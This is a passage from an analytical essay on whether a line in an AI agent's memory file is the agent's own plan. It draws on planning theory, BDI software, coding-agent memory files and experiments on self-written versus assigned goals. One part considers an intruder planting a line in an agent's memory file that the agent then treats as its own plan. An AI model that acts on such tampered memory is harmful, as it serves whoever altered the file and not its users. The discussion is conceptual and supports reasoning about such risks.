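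The party goal was in the character's initial description, which the character did not write. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini still count it as the character's desire, so on their view a sentence written by someone else can express an agent's desire. By the same reasoning, the user's line in case B could be the agent's plan.

They do set one limit, which is that a marionette can move in complicated ways without wanting anything. They suggest that this is because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that very movement. In case B, the agent leaves the report page alone because the user wanted it to, but that isn't enough to make it a marionette, since Maria writes the flood report because her manager wants it and she isn't one. The user never thought about most of what the agent does in following the line, such as searching for the remaining uses of the old library. An agent whose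 user dictated every step would be much closer to a marionette.

The case is stronger for desires than for intentions. Bratman's account requires intentions to resist reconsideration, and although the characters' plans guide what they do, the party example does not show that the plans meet this requirement. Bradley (2025), in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, doubts that these agents have even beliefs and desires, and argues that both their behavior and their design count against it.

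One objection is that the model has to read and interpret the text, whereas nobody has to read their own intentions. Clark and Chalmers answered the same objection about Otto by saying that if he and his notebook form one system, information passing between them moves within that system, as it does within a brain. This reply works for an agent only if we already have reason to treat the model and its files as one system. The software presents the memory file as the output of a tool, which doesn't support treating them that way, but the agent depends on the file for its past decisions, which does.

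People keep their intentions through dreamless sleep because they remain in a condition that will guide them when they wake. An agent may likewise keep an intention between sessions, even though nothing is running, because its file and trained parameters remain and will together guide the next session. The difficulty is that the parameters also serve every other user's conversations, so only the file is specific to this agent's plan.

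Forgery is the hardest objection. If a sentence is the agent's plan because of its role, then a sentence that an intruder slips into the file is the agent's plan too. A defender can compare this with a surgeon who implants an intention in a patient's brain. The patient wakes up with the intention, looks for means to carry it out, and rejects whatever conflicts with it. It seems fair to say that the patient *has* the intention but did not *form* it. This answers the objection, but it means that a plan's role can settle only whether an agent has an intention, not whether the agent is responsible for having formed it.

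### The same agent in the next session

We can say that the agent in case A did form the plan only if we treat the two sessions as one agent. John Locke thought that memory makes someone the same person over time. His modern followers add other psychological links, including the link between an intention and the action that later carries it out. Bratman draws on this tradition. In his view, when a person plans on Monday and follows through on Thursday, this saves effort and also helps make the planner and the person acting the same agent.

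This risks being circular. The line is supposed to be the agent's own because the same agent wrote it, and the two sessions are supposed to be the same agent because the second continues the first's plans. If continuing a plan were enough to make it one's own, the agent in case B could make the user's plan its own just by following it. But if a friend finishes a novelist's last book from her outline, the friend does not become the novelist, and the outline is still the novelist's work.

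Joseph Butler made a similar complaint about Locke in 1736, arguing that remembering one's own past presupposes being the same person. Later philosophers replied by describing the links without mentioning identity. Derek Parfit, for example, suggested that someone about to divide into two people could "quasi-intend" what each of them would do. We can then say that two sessions belong to one agent if enough links of the right kind connect them, and no single plan has to establish this. In case B, the second session might inherit half-finished code, a log and several other plans from the first. That could be enough to make them one agent, but the first session would not have passed the line about the date code to the second.

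*Against Coercion* (2026) applies the psychological view of identity to AI agents and notes that the view requires links with a proper causal mechanism. The paper argues that within a session, the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, carries beliefs and intentions forward. Between sessions, the file carries them, and the user can edit it. Whether a link through the file connects two sessions therefore depends on how the text got there.

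Other recent papers disagree about what the agent is. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) defines an agent's identity as whatever stays sufficiently similar over time, which depends on the level of abstraction used to pick out the agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) holds that the agent consists of its stored identity, memory and code, and can survive the replacement of both its model and the software that runs it. On that view, the user in case B has edited part of the agent. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) also allows an agent to keep its history when its model changes, but warns that the new model may use the same memories differently. The date-code line could therefore stay the same after a model change but no longer work as a plan.

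*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) distinguishes five things that a model's "I" might refer to, and they give different answers about case A:

- If "I" refers to the model's parameters, the same "I" wrote the line and reads it, but it is also talking to a great many strangers.
- If it refers to the family of related models, even a newer version would be reading its own note.
- If it refers to a single running instance, someone else wrote the line.
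- If it refers to a goal or a set of preferences, the answer depends on whether these have continued, and the threat of circularity returns.

Agents may not have a settled view of whether a stored plan is their own intention or an instruction. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examined agents that developers had given a persona and left running, with automatic check-ins while no user was present. When a user next wrote, some agents identified themselves as the underlying model, with replies like "I'm Claude, an AI assistant", even though they seemed to carry on the work appropriately. The study covered one family of models and one set of software. The finding suggests that an agent might follow a line in its memory correctly and still think someone else wrote it.

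### The four cases

None of these philosophers discusses the date-code line, but their views have implications for it. The table gives the agent's position at the start of the second session, before it decides what to do about the line.

| View | A: agent's line, unnamed | B: user's line, unnamed | C: user's line, labeled as the agent's | D: agent's line, sent by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Chalmers, keeping past endorsement | Already the agent's plan | Not yet its plan | Not yet its plan | Doubtful, since the message is not a constant resource |
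| Clark and Chalmers, dropping past endorsement | Already its plan | Already its plan | Already its plan | Not yet its plan |
| Grünbaum | A message | A message | A message | A message |
| Barnett, if the file is outside the agent's mind | Testimony from an unknown source | The same as in A | Testimony that seems to be its own | Testimony that seems to be the user's |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | Its plan, if the software uses it as one | The same as in A | The same as in A | Something it has observed |
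| Continuity through plans | A link to the earlier session | No link | No link, despite the label | A link only if the user's copying counts |

The first two columns differ most on what is true before the agent opens the file. Suppose the agent fixes the misspelled heading on the report page before reading its memory. If the line in case A was already its plan, it has acted against its own intention, like a person who forgets an appointment. If the line was only a message, the agent has merely acted without knowing about an earlier decision.

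In case B, it is hard to believe that the agent acted against its own intention, because the user would have had to give it that intention by typing in a file overnight, while no session was running. This is a good reason to keep requiring past endorsement for the period before the agent reads the line. Once the agent has read the line and begun to organize its work around it, that reason no longer applies, because the agent has then adopted the plan.

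The label in case C gives the agent misleading evidence about the past. If a prankster imitated Otto's handwriting, Otto might reasonably trust the new entry as much as his own, and he would be wrong about where it came from. The agent may write "as I planned" just as reasonably, but the plan was not made in any earlier session.

Case D resembles being reminded of a decision. A woman tells a friend that she will resign in June, and in May the friend mentions it. If this revives her intention, she is still carrying out her own plan. But if she remembers nothing of the decision, she has only learned that she once made it, and she now has to decide whether to resign. An agent whose memory file no longer contains the line is in the same position as the woman who remembers nothing. If the file still contains the line, the user's message may simply prompt the agent to look there.

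## How agent software stores plans and ranks their authors

A programmer has to decide what software will do with a stored plan, even if philosophers can leave open whether the plan is an intention. Since the 1980s, researchers have built programs on Bratman's theory, and these give some idea of what a system needs to hold to a plan. They are weaker evidence that the theory is true, because the designers started from it.

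### A filter for new options

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) designed an agent that needs time to think. While it deliberates, the world may change in ways that undermine its assumptions, so they let the agent's existing plans limit what it thinks about.

The design keeps recipes apart from adopted plans. Recipes sit in a plan library and amount to beliefs about which actions would achieve which results. An agent could know ten ways of moving date code to a new library without intending to use any of them. The adopted plans have their own store, and they shape further decisions in these steps:

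1. A means-end reasoner proposes ways of completing the adopted plans, and an opportunity analyzer proposes options when something in the surroundings changes.
2. A compatibility filter compares each option with the adopted plans and passes the compatible ones on to deliberation.
3. A filter override checks the options at the same time for signs of importance. If an incompatible option triggers it, that option goes to deliberation too, and the plan it conflicts with is open for reconsideration.
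4. Deliberation weighs the options and produces an intention, which joins the adopted plans.

Suppose the date-code line is among the adopted plans when the agent notices the misspelled heading. The opportunity analyzer proposes fixing the heading, and the filter rejects the proposal because it would mean editing the report page too early. A spelling mistake is unlikely to trigger the override. If the page were showing customers' passwords, the override could send the problem to deliberation, where the agent might still decide to finish the date code first.

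The filter has to take less computation than the deliberation it saves. A simple filter might check only whether two actions overlap in time and place, and Bratman and colleagues accept that it will sometimes pass an incompatible option or block a compatible one. Working out exactly how much an option matters would itself be deliberation, so the override also has to rely on signs it can check quickly, such as a large difference in price.

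"Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" uses the example of Rosie, a robot assigned to fix a faulty video display. Rosie decides to replace the picture tube and brings a new one along. In the paper's terms, Rosie is cautious when an option incompatible with this plan triggers the override, which lets the option be considered anyway, and bold when it does not.

| What Rosie finds on arrival | What Rosie does | Does it pay? |
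|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, since this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, since the repair is only slightly better and the thinking delays the next job |
| The old tube is repairable but will soon fail again | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, since the thinking changes nothing |
| Another spare tube, worse than Rosie's | Carries on | Yes |
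| Another spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | Carries on | No |
| Another spare tube, slightly better but slow to compare | Carries on | Yes |

No setting of the override handles all six cases correctly. If Rosie reconsiders whenever it might save an expensive tube, it will catch the contrast problem but also waste time on the old tube that will soon fail.

In every row, Rosie either keeps or reconsiders its own choice of means. It never reconsiders the repair itself, which somebody else assigned. Yet the design puts assigned tasks and self-chosen means in the same store of adopted plans, and the filter treats them alike.

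### Conditions for giving up a plan

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined commitment in logical terms in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). In their definition, an agent *x* has a *persistent goal* that *p* when:

P-GOAL(*x*, *p*) = GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*))

An agent has a persistent goal if it has the goal that *p* be true later, believes that *p* is not true yet, and will not drop the goal before it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be. An agent with the persistent goal of finishing the date code keeps at it until it thinks the work is finished or impossible. Cohen and Levesque called this commitment fanatical. It is much firmer than Bratman's norm of stability requires, since finding a better use for the time would be no reason to stop.

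They therefore defined a weaker version with an extra condition *q*, which can be the agent's reason for having the goal. The agent may also drop the goal if it comes to believe that *q* is false. In case A, *q* might be "this order saves work", and in case B, "the user wants this order". The agent in A could then drop the plan if it found that the order saves no work, but in B it would need to learn that the user does not want the order. The same definition covers both goals. Only *q* depends on who wrote the line, so an agent that does not know the author cannot tell which condition to monitor.

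Programs in this tradition are called belief-desire-intention software. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe beliefs as the system's information, desires as its motivation, and intentions as the results of its deliberation. They also distinguish three strategies for keeping a commitment, which differ in what can end the commitment.

| Strategy | The agent intends *p* until | What would stop work on the date code |
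|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes *p* | The agent believes that the work is finished |
| Single-minded | It believes *p*, or no longer believes *p* possible | The same, or the new library turns out to be unable to read the old records |
| Open-minded | It believes *p*, or *p* is no longer among its goals | Either of these, or the user cancels the move and the agent gives up the goal |

A blind agent would keep moving code after the user cancelled the project. Of the three, only the open-minded agent drops an intention when its goals change, so a system that works for other people seems to need something like this strategy.

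In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how often an agent should rethink its plans, using a simulated grid called Tileworld, where holes appear and disappear. The agent scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before planning again, while a cautious one replanned after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents when it changed fast. The result also depended on how long planning took.

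An invented example shows why. Suppose a hole is 12 moves away and planning takes as long as 2 moves. The bold agent plans once and the cautious agent plans 12 times, so the cautious agent's extra planning takes as long as 22 moves. If the hole vanishes after the third move, the bold agent wastes the other 9 moves, while the cautious agent's extra planning has taken only as long as 4 moves by then. Let *v* be the chance that the hole vanishes at that point. The cautious agent does better on average when 22(1 − *v*) + 4*v* < 9*v*, so *v* must be above about 81%. If planning takes only a quarter of a move, the condition is 2.75(1 − *v*) + 0.5*v* < 9*v*, and *v* must be above about 24%.

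This argument for sticking to plans therefore weakens as thinking takes less time and effort. That matters for language-model agents, which can reread and reassess a short plan in seconds. Faster thinking does not affect Bratman's other argument, that people who rely on an agent's plans need those plans to stay stable.

*Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) describes a very cautious design for chat programs that can start conversations, in which the model reconsiders every planned message just before delivery. Suppose a user mentions an interview tomorrow, and the program plans a good-luck message for the morning. If the user reports that evening that the interview is off, the check is meant to stop the outdated message. This makes sense for messages, since one more check is a small burden after a gap of several hours. But these planned messages persist without resisting reconsideration, so they are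 closer to reminders than to intentions in Bratman's sense.

### Goals with a source tag

None of these definitions includes where a goal came from. Jason, a programming language for belief-desire-intention agents, does record this. Each belief in a Jason program has a source tag: `source(percept)` for something the agent perceived, `source(self)` for a note it made itself, or the name of another agent that told it.

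Goals carry the same tags. Suppose an agent called `user` sends a message asking for `finish(dates)`. By default, the software creates the goal `!finish(dates)[source(user)]` and looks for a recipe that fits it. If there is one, the receiving agent starts a new intention. When the receiving agent's own program sets the same goal, the tag is `source(self)`.

The tag affects how a Jason agent commits to and pursues the goal only if the programmer makes it do so. A recipe written for `+!finish(dates)` applies no matter who set the goal, and the resulting intention runs the same way. If the programmer writes the recipe for `+!finish(dates)[source(user)]` instead, it applies only to the user's request. The programmer can also have the agent turn down requests from certain senders, or ask the user before dropping a goal that came from the user.

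Maria's flood report was similar, because once she had adopted the plan, its origin mattered mainly for determining who could cancel it. A Jason agent also keeps its record of where a goal came from after adopting the goal, whereas the agent reading the date-code line has no such record.

The agent in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) keeps only part of this record. Its language model extracts facts and a goal from a user's question, such as how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon. The model stores the distance and the speed it needs as entries tagged `source: user`. It then turns the goal into an intention with a type, a description, a test for completion and a list of missing values, but no author. The agent keeps working until it passes the test or reaches a limit on attempts.

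In that system every goal comes from the user, so nobody needs the missing tag yet. Its recipes, however, can come from different agents. The model writes them as it works, the software saves them in a file, and a new agent can start with a library that another agent built. The new agent looks for a recipe that fits its problem, whichever agent wrote it. The system is more useful as an example of this design than as proof that it works well. With a small model, it answered 5 of 53 test questions correctly on a single pass, whether or not it started with another agent's recipes.

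### Memory files in current products

Claude Code keeps the user's text and the model's in separate files. A June 2026 table in Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists the user as the author of CLAUDE.md, which holds "instructions and rules", and Claude as the author of "auto memory", which holds "learnings and patterns". By November, Anthropic was describing four types of note that Claude saves for itself. The date-code line would belong in the `project` type, which covers ongoing work, deadlines and decisions that Claude can't work out from the code.

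Both kinds of text load before the user types anything, but not in the same way.

| | CLAUDE.md | Claude's own notes |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of a session | The project's main file, in full unless it is enormous | The first 200 lines or 25 KB of an index |
| Later in the session | Files in subfolders, when Claude works there | The notes themselves, when Claude opens them |
| In a helper agent with a fresh context | Usually loads | Does not load |
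| Recorded with the text | No author for each line | The type of note and the time of writing |

The difference in loading could affect whether Claude reads a plan before acting. If the user puts the date-code line in the main CLAUDE.md, the whole line is in the input from the start. When Claude saves it as a note instead, the input may contain only an index entry until Claude opens the file, so Claude could fix the heading on the report page before reading the plan.

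Claude can hand part of a job to a helper agent that starts with an empty conversation. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* explains that the helper receives CLAUDE.md and the task Claude writes for it, but not the main session's notes. The user's standing plans therefore usually reach the helper, but Claude's own plans reach it only if Claude repeats them in the task.

When the context window fills up during a long session, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary. It then reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md word for word from disk, along with the index of Claude's notes. If Claude formed a plan during the conversation but didn't save it, Claude has only the summary's description of that plan.

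None of this forces the model to do anything. Anthropic describes both kinds of memory as "context, not enforced configuration", and warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions. A user who needs a guarantee can write a hook, a command that Claude Code runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides. A hook could block every edit to the report page until the date code passes its tests. It would then act as a filter of admissibility with no override, even if the model had no intention of finishing the date code.

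The two files also do not reliably show who wrote a sentence. Claude can draft a CLAUDE.md by examining the project, and a user can ask it to add a line there. Because the software delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message, a later session receives Claude's own sentence under the user's role, much as in case D. The user can also edit Claude's notes, as in case B. A note's type doesn't reliably show who wrote it either, since Claude uses the `feedback` type for corrections that came from the user.

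Several other coding agents read a similar file called AGENTS.md, which Claude Code also reads by default if the project has no CLAUDE.md. Cursor and GitHub Copilot have their own rule files. Teams often share these files, so a colleague, rather than the user or the agent, may have written a given line.

Some products show the user a plan instead of storing it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking could set out a plan at the start of a response so the user could redirect it while it was still working.

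### Published rules on whose text counts

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the instructions a model may receive. From the highest authority to the lowest, the order is:

1. Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation
2. System rules and messages from OpenAI
3. The developer's messages
4. The user's messages
5. Guidelines, which the context can override
6. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text, which have no authority

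The model's own earlier messages therefore rank at the bottom, at the same level as a calculator's output. The model should not let them influence how it interprets higher-level principles. This ranking comes from the October 2025 version, and OpenAI's notes on later updates, up to August 2026, mention no change to it.

Applied to the four cases, the ranking gives a surprising result. Suppose an OpenAI model reads its memory file with a tool.

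| Case | How the line arrives | Its authority by default |
|---|---|---|
| A: the agent's line | Tool message | None |
| B: the user's line | Tool message | None |
| C: the user's line, labeled as the agent's | Tool message | None |
| D: the agent's line, pasted by the user | User message | The user's, unless the user puts it in quotation marks |

A line the user wrote has no authority in case B, and a line the agent wrote has the user's authority in case D. The rules therefore rank text by the channel it arrives through, which only roughly matches who wrote it. This is probably unavoidable, since the role is often the only evidence a model has of who wrote the text.

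A higher-ranking instruction can give the file authority. If the developer has told the model to follow the plans in its memory, the line has authority in A, B and C. OpenAI also clarified in October 2025 that a model may sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. An agent asked to continue yesterday's repairs could reasonably treat the line that way. When the origin of an instruction is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to lean toward asking the user before doing anything with serious consequences.

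Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats stored text as a security question. It says that channels only Claude can write to are usually safer than channels that users or operators can write to. How much safer depends on how easily someone could tamper with them and whether Claude can inspect them, and Claude should never assume that any channel is completely secure. The constitution also asks Claude to make any approvals easy to check when it writes memories to itself.

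A file can be a reliable record of what Claude wrote without its contents having authority. If only Claude could write to the file, a later session would have good reason to believe that an earlier session wrote the date-code line and meant it. That would not by itself give the line priority over a user's request. Claude Code's notes don't fully meet this condition, because users can edit them.

### Whether the rules reverse the philosophers' order

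In Bratman's theory, a person's own plan binds them as soon as they form it, and somebody else's plan does so only once they adopt it. OpenAI's ranking appears to reverse this completely, since the user's plan counts as soon as it arrives and the model's own earlier plan has no authority.

Separating authority from commitment removes much of the difficulty. Authority determines which instruction wins when two conflict. Maria's commitment to getting the river data by Wednesday organizes her week even though her manager could overrule it. Likewise, a model can keep to its own order of work despite passing ideas, while being ready to give it up if the user objects. The model must also still adopt the user's plan, even if its training to do what users ask makes it do so almost at once.

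The model's own plans can get their force from the user's plans. OpenAI allows a model to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions, so any plan it makes is a means to an end someone else set. If the agent in case A abandons its order of work without settling on another way to finish the repairs, it breaks the norm of means-end coherence with respect to the user's task.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* also treats the origin of a goal as less important than who can withdraw permission to pursue it. It counts an agent as autonomous if nobody can revoke its mandate, even when its goals came from outside. A coding agent that works for a developer is delegated, because the developer can revoke its mandate. In case A, then, the agent devised the order of work, but the user can end its authority to do any of the work.

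The part of the reversal that concerns stability remains. OpenAI requires a model acting on a user's behalf to stay within an agreed scope, which covers matters such as what it may do and how much it may spend. The model must not depart from the scope, even when doing so seems better for the user, unless the user or developer who agreed to it approves a change. This requirement works much like one of Raz's exclusionary reasons, and it is firmer than anything Bratman asks of a person's own plans. The ranking gives no such protection to a plan the model makes for itself within the scope.

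But the agreed scope can come from the assistant. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London, with a hotel near Canary Wharf. The assistant proposes nonstop flights, a limit of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks whether to go ahead. Once the user agrees, the assistant may not exceed its own limit without asking. Similarly, if the user in case A had read the agent's line about the date code and approved it as part of the scope, the agent would have to ask before changing the plan it had written.

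## Experiments on people with their own and assigned plans

A programmer can decide whether software will treat a plan differently because of who wrote it, but finding out whether people do so takes experiments. Psychologists have tested whether people stick to a choice more firmly than their desires alone would explain, and what happens when someone else supplies the goal or the plan.

### Keeping to a restaurant that is now farther away

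Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, had fifty students play a computer game. Each player moved a hungry character across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two equally distant restaurants. The instructions were to reach one in as few steps as possible, and did not mention intentions. At every step, the character had a 10% chance of drifting to a different neighboring square from the one the player chose.

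In the last of ten trials, the experimenters caused the drift deliberately. On the first step that took the character toward one restaurant and away from the other, the drift pushed the character the opposite way. If both restaurants had been eight steps away, for example, the one the player was heading for would now be nine steps away and the other seven. Still, 35 of the 50 players went on to their original restaurant. The experimenters ran the same trial 50 times with a program that chooses its steps to maximize expected utility, with a little random error, and it never went to the original restaurant.

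Carrying on added only two steps to the journey, so these players gave up little and may just have kept going in the direction they had started. That explanation is less convincing for a second experiment, in which some maps had a fork where one path led to a single restaurant and the other, equally short, kept both within reach. When twenty students reached the fork after four steps, they took the path to a single restaurant about 86% of the time. In an online repetition, the figure was 64% when the fork came after four steps and 34% when it came at the start. The program showed no bias toward either path, wherever the fork came. People seem to have kept both restaurants within reach until they had decided on one, and then given up the other.

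A third experiment tested planning further ahead. Whenever a player reached one of two targets, a new one appeared elsewhere, so the player always had an old target and a new one to choose from. When one target was five steps farther away than the other, players went to the farther one in 17% of trials if it was the old target and in 4% if it was new. This is what one would expect if they had already planned to go to the old target next.

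These results count against the idea that people care only about reaching a restaurant and how many steps it takes. They do not refute every theory based on desire, because a player who also dislikes working out a new route could maximize expected utility by keeping to the old one.

### Time to think and other people

In *Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues tested whether people commit in order to save effort by adding a pause of two or five seconds after every drift. Only 30% of players in each pause group kept to the original restaurant, compared with 70% of players who had no pause. Each pause group had only 20 people at the time of the report, so 30% is six people.

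The drop suggests that saving effort is part of the explanation. It also makes these players look like Bratman's *would-change* cases. But the screen went blank during the pause, which may have broken the players' momentum as well as giving them time to think, and some players persisted despite the pause.

The other explanation is social. Someone who keeps to a plan is easier for others to predict, and people may carry this habit into things they do alone. When players were alone, 70% kept to the original restaurant. This rose to 86% in a group of 50 who played with another person sitting behind them, and to 88% in another group, who believed that a second person was playing on the same map. The increase was statistically significant with the second player (*p* = 0.027) and narrowly missed significance with the onlooker (*p* = 0.054).

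*Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in which people committed more strongly in front of others. An onlooker made people commit sooner, while another person playing in parallel made them commit later. This fits Bratman's point that stable plans help people coordinate, though an audience could strengthen commitment without being its source.

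In all these games, the players chose the restaurant themselves. The games are evidence that settling on something affects what people do next, but they don't test whether it matters who made the choice. An experimenter could test this by assigning half the players a restaurant to head for and then giving everyone the same push.

### Goals written by a language model

In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) varied who wrote people's goals. In a preregistered experiment, 470 American adults first wrote at least 100 words about their past year. Half of them, chosen at random, then wrote three personal goals. The others received three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, and retyped them word for word. The study ran around the New Year and excluded anyone who had already made resolutions.

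The researchers had another model score each goal on whether it was specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Participants rated how committed they were to each goal and how much the three goals felt like their own. Two weeks later, 332 of them returned and reported whether they had taken at least one concrete action toward each goal.

| Measure | Wrote their own goals | Received goals from the model |
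|---|---|---|
| Quality of the goals, from 1 to 5 | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Felt ownership, from 1 to 7 | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment, from 1 to 7 | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Commitment two weeks later | 5.67 | 4.35 |
| Acted on two or more goals | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The initial gap was 1.38 standard deviations for ownership and 1.19 for commitment, which is very large for a psychology experiment. The model's goals were better as written, but people were less likely to act on them. Participants who wrote their own goals also remembered them more accurately.

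Commitment fell by 0.41 points among people who had written their own goals and by only 0.05 in the other group, though it remained higher among those who had written their own. Chi and colleagues attribute the smaller fall to a floor effect, meaning that commitment in that group was already too low to fall much further. But that group's score of 4.53 is above the middle of the scale, which runs from 1 to 7. The experiment therefore shows that people who wrote their own goals started out more committed, but not that their commitment was more stable.

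### What the mediation analysis leaves open

Chi and colleagues conclude from a mediation analysis that felt ownership explains much of the difference. The analysis divides the effect of authorship into an indirect effect, which goes through ownership, and a direct effect, which is what authorship still predicts after controlling for ownership. The indirect effect is *a* × *b*, where *a* is the effect of writing one's own goals on ownership and *b* is the relation between ownership and the outcome among people in the same group.

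For action after two weeks, the indirect effect through ownership was 0.41 and the direct effect was 0.84, on the logarithmic scale that such analyses use for yes-or-no outcomes, so ownership accounted for about a third of the total effect. It accounted for at least 84% of the effect on each rating from the first session, including commitment. The quality score explained none of the difference in commitment.

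Because assignment was random, *a* is a real effect of the procedure. Ownership itself was not randomly assigned, so *b* could look like an effect of ownership when something else raises both ownership and action.

The content of the goals could explain why ownership ratings predict what people do. Suppose a woman writes that she has had a lonely year, and the model gives her the goal of joining a running club by March 1. She hates running, but had been thinking of calling her brother every Sunday, and would have chosen that if she had written her own goal. She will probably say that the running goal doesn't feel like hers, and she will probably not run. Her ownership rating would predict what she did with either goal, but the cause could be how well the goal suited her. The quality score cannot rule this out, because the running goal is specific and measurable even though it doesn't suit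 her.

Participants rated their ownership before they had a chance to act, which, according to the study, makes the causal direction unambiguous. The later actions could not have caused the earlier ratings, but the woman's dislike of running came before both and could have influenced them.

The participants also knew that a model had written the goals, so some may have been reacting to AI, and goals from a human coach might have worked better. Writing a goal also takes thought that retyping one does not, which may help people remember the goal whether or not it feels like theirs. The result is strong evidence that giving people finished goals from a model leads them to do less, but weaker evidence that a lack of ownership is the reason.

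### If-then plans

A person can also have a goal already and get only the plan from someone else. Psychologists have often studied this with if-then plans, or *implementation intentions*, which tie an action to a situation, such as "If I sit down at my desk after school, I will open my textbook." An experimenter can ask people to write such a plan or give them one.

In a randomized trial published in 2009, Christopher Armitage asked some participants to make their own if-then plans for drinking less alcohol and assigned others a plan. Both groups cut down, and neither kind of plan was clearly better.

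Plans generally have small effects on drinking, so a difference between two kinds of plan is hard to detect. Cooke, McEwan and Norman (2022), in *The effect of forming implementation intentions on alcohol consumption*, combined 16 studies and found an average reduction in weekly drinking of only 0.14 standard deviations. The reduction was 0.34 in studies that used a "volitional help sheet", on which people match listed situations with listed responses, and 0.07 in studies that used the standard format. The sheet lets people choose their plan without having to compose it, which may help, but the uncertainty ranges for the two figures overlap, and the studies differed in other ways.

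The evidence from children is more extensive. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) combined 52 results covering 12,957 children. If-then plans improved performance by 0.31 standard deviations on average, or 0.18 without outliers. The experimenter supplied the plan in 33 of the 52 cases, the children wrote their own in 14, and they chose from examples in 5.

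Who made the plan did not reliably predict how well it worked. In one version of the analysis, the experimenter's plans tended to work better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the studies reported that children had trouble writing good plans, so the lower quality of their plans could have hidden an advantage of making one's own. The analysis also compared different studies, with different tasks and ages, and the source of the plan was not randomly assigned.

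Still, nothing here resembles the large gap in the experiment on personal goals. This may be because a child who already wants to do well on a test has a use for a good plan, whoever made it, while the lonely woman had no use for a plan to run. If-then plans also work by making people notice the right moment and act promptly, which may depend more on how well they have learned the plan than on whether it feels like theirs.

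A person's reasons for having the plan might matter too. Pursuing a goal for one's own reasons has benefits, and Holding, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) ask whether the same is true of using an if-then plan for one's own reasons. Of two people given the same study plan, one might use it because it seems sensible and the other to stop a parent nagging.

### Assigned goals and the reason for them

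In research on goals at work, Gary Latham had found that people performed about as well with goals a supervisor assigned as with goals they had helped to set. Miriam Erez had found that they performed worse with assigned goals. To resolve the dispute, the two designed a series of experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator, and published the results in 1988.

Much of the disagreement came from how the experimenters assigned the goals. In Latham's studies they explained why the goal was worth reaching, while in Erez's they curtly told people what to do. Assigned goals with a rationale worked about as well as jointly set ones, and the curt instructions worked less well. The experimenters who gave a rationale were also friendlier, so the experiments do not fully separate the effect of the reason from the effect of the tone.

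If Maria's manager says only "finish the flood report by Friday", Maria may do it grudgingly. If the manager adds that the council votes on flood defenses on Monday, Maria can see why Friday matters and may come to want the report finished too, even though the manager set the deadline.

### Authorship, choice and felt ownership

When people say "my plan", they often mean that they worked it out (authorship), that they decided to follow it (choice), or that they feel it is theirs (felt ownership). These do not always occur together. A cook who picks a recipe from a book has chosen a plan that someone else devised, and after twenty years may feel that it is their own.

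| Design | Authorship | Choice | Felt ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation games | Experimenters supplied both destinations | Every player chose | Not varied |
| Personal goals | Varied | Varied together with authorship | Measured, but not varied separately |
| If-then plans, written or supplied | Varied | Usually varied together with authorship | Not varied separately |
| Help sheets | Experimenters wrote the options | Participants chose among them | Not varied separately |
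| Assigned and jointly set goals | Varied in part | Varied, along with the explanation | Not varied separately |

Adding one more group to the experiment on personal goals could separate authorship from choice. The model would write ten goals for each person in this group, and the person would pick three. If these people were as committed as those who wrote their own goals, choice would be what mattered. If they were no more committed than people who received three finished goals, authorship would look more important.

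Bratman's norms apply to plans that a person has adopted. The participants who retyped the model's goals never had to agree to pursue them. Their lower commitment may therefore mean that many had not adopted the goals, which is what planning theory would lead us to expect. The result doesn't show that an adopted plan binds people less when somebody else wrote it. To test that, researchers would have to compare people who had all decided to pursue their goals and see whether those with someone else's goals dropped them sooner.

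The studies of assigned goals come closer to such a test. People who were given a good reason for a goal seem to have adopted it and worked as hard as if they had helped to set it. That supports drawing the main distinction between adopted and unadopted plans. But findings about how people behave do not settle whether the players ought to have kept walking to the more distant restaurant.

### Why the results may not hold for language models

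Language models can differ from people even when both choose their own goals. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave five models a game that earlier researchers had used with people. The player fills a net with crabs, octopuses or fish, and loses all progress by switching to a different animal. Offers change over time, so switching is sometimes worth the loss. Players score 0 if they switch at the best point, above 0 if they persist too long, and below 0 if they switch too early.

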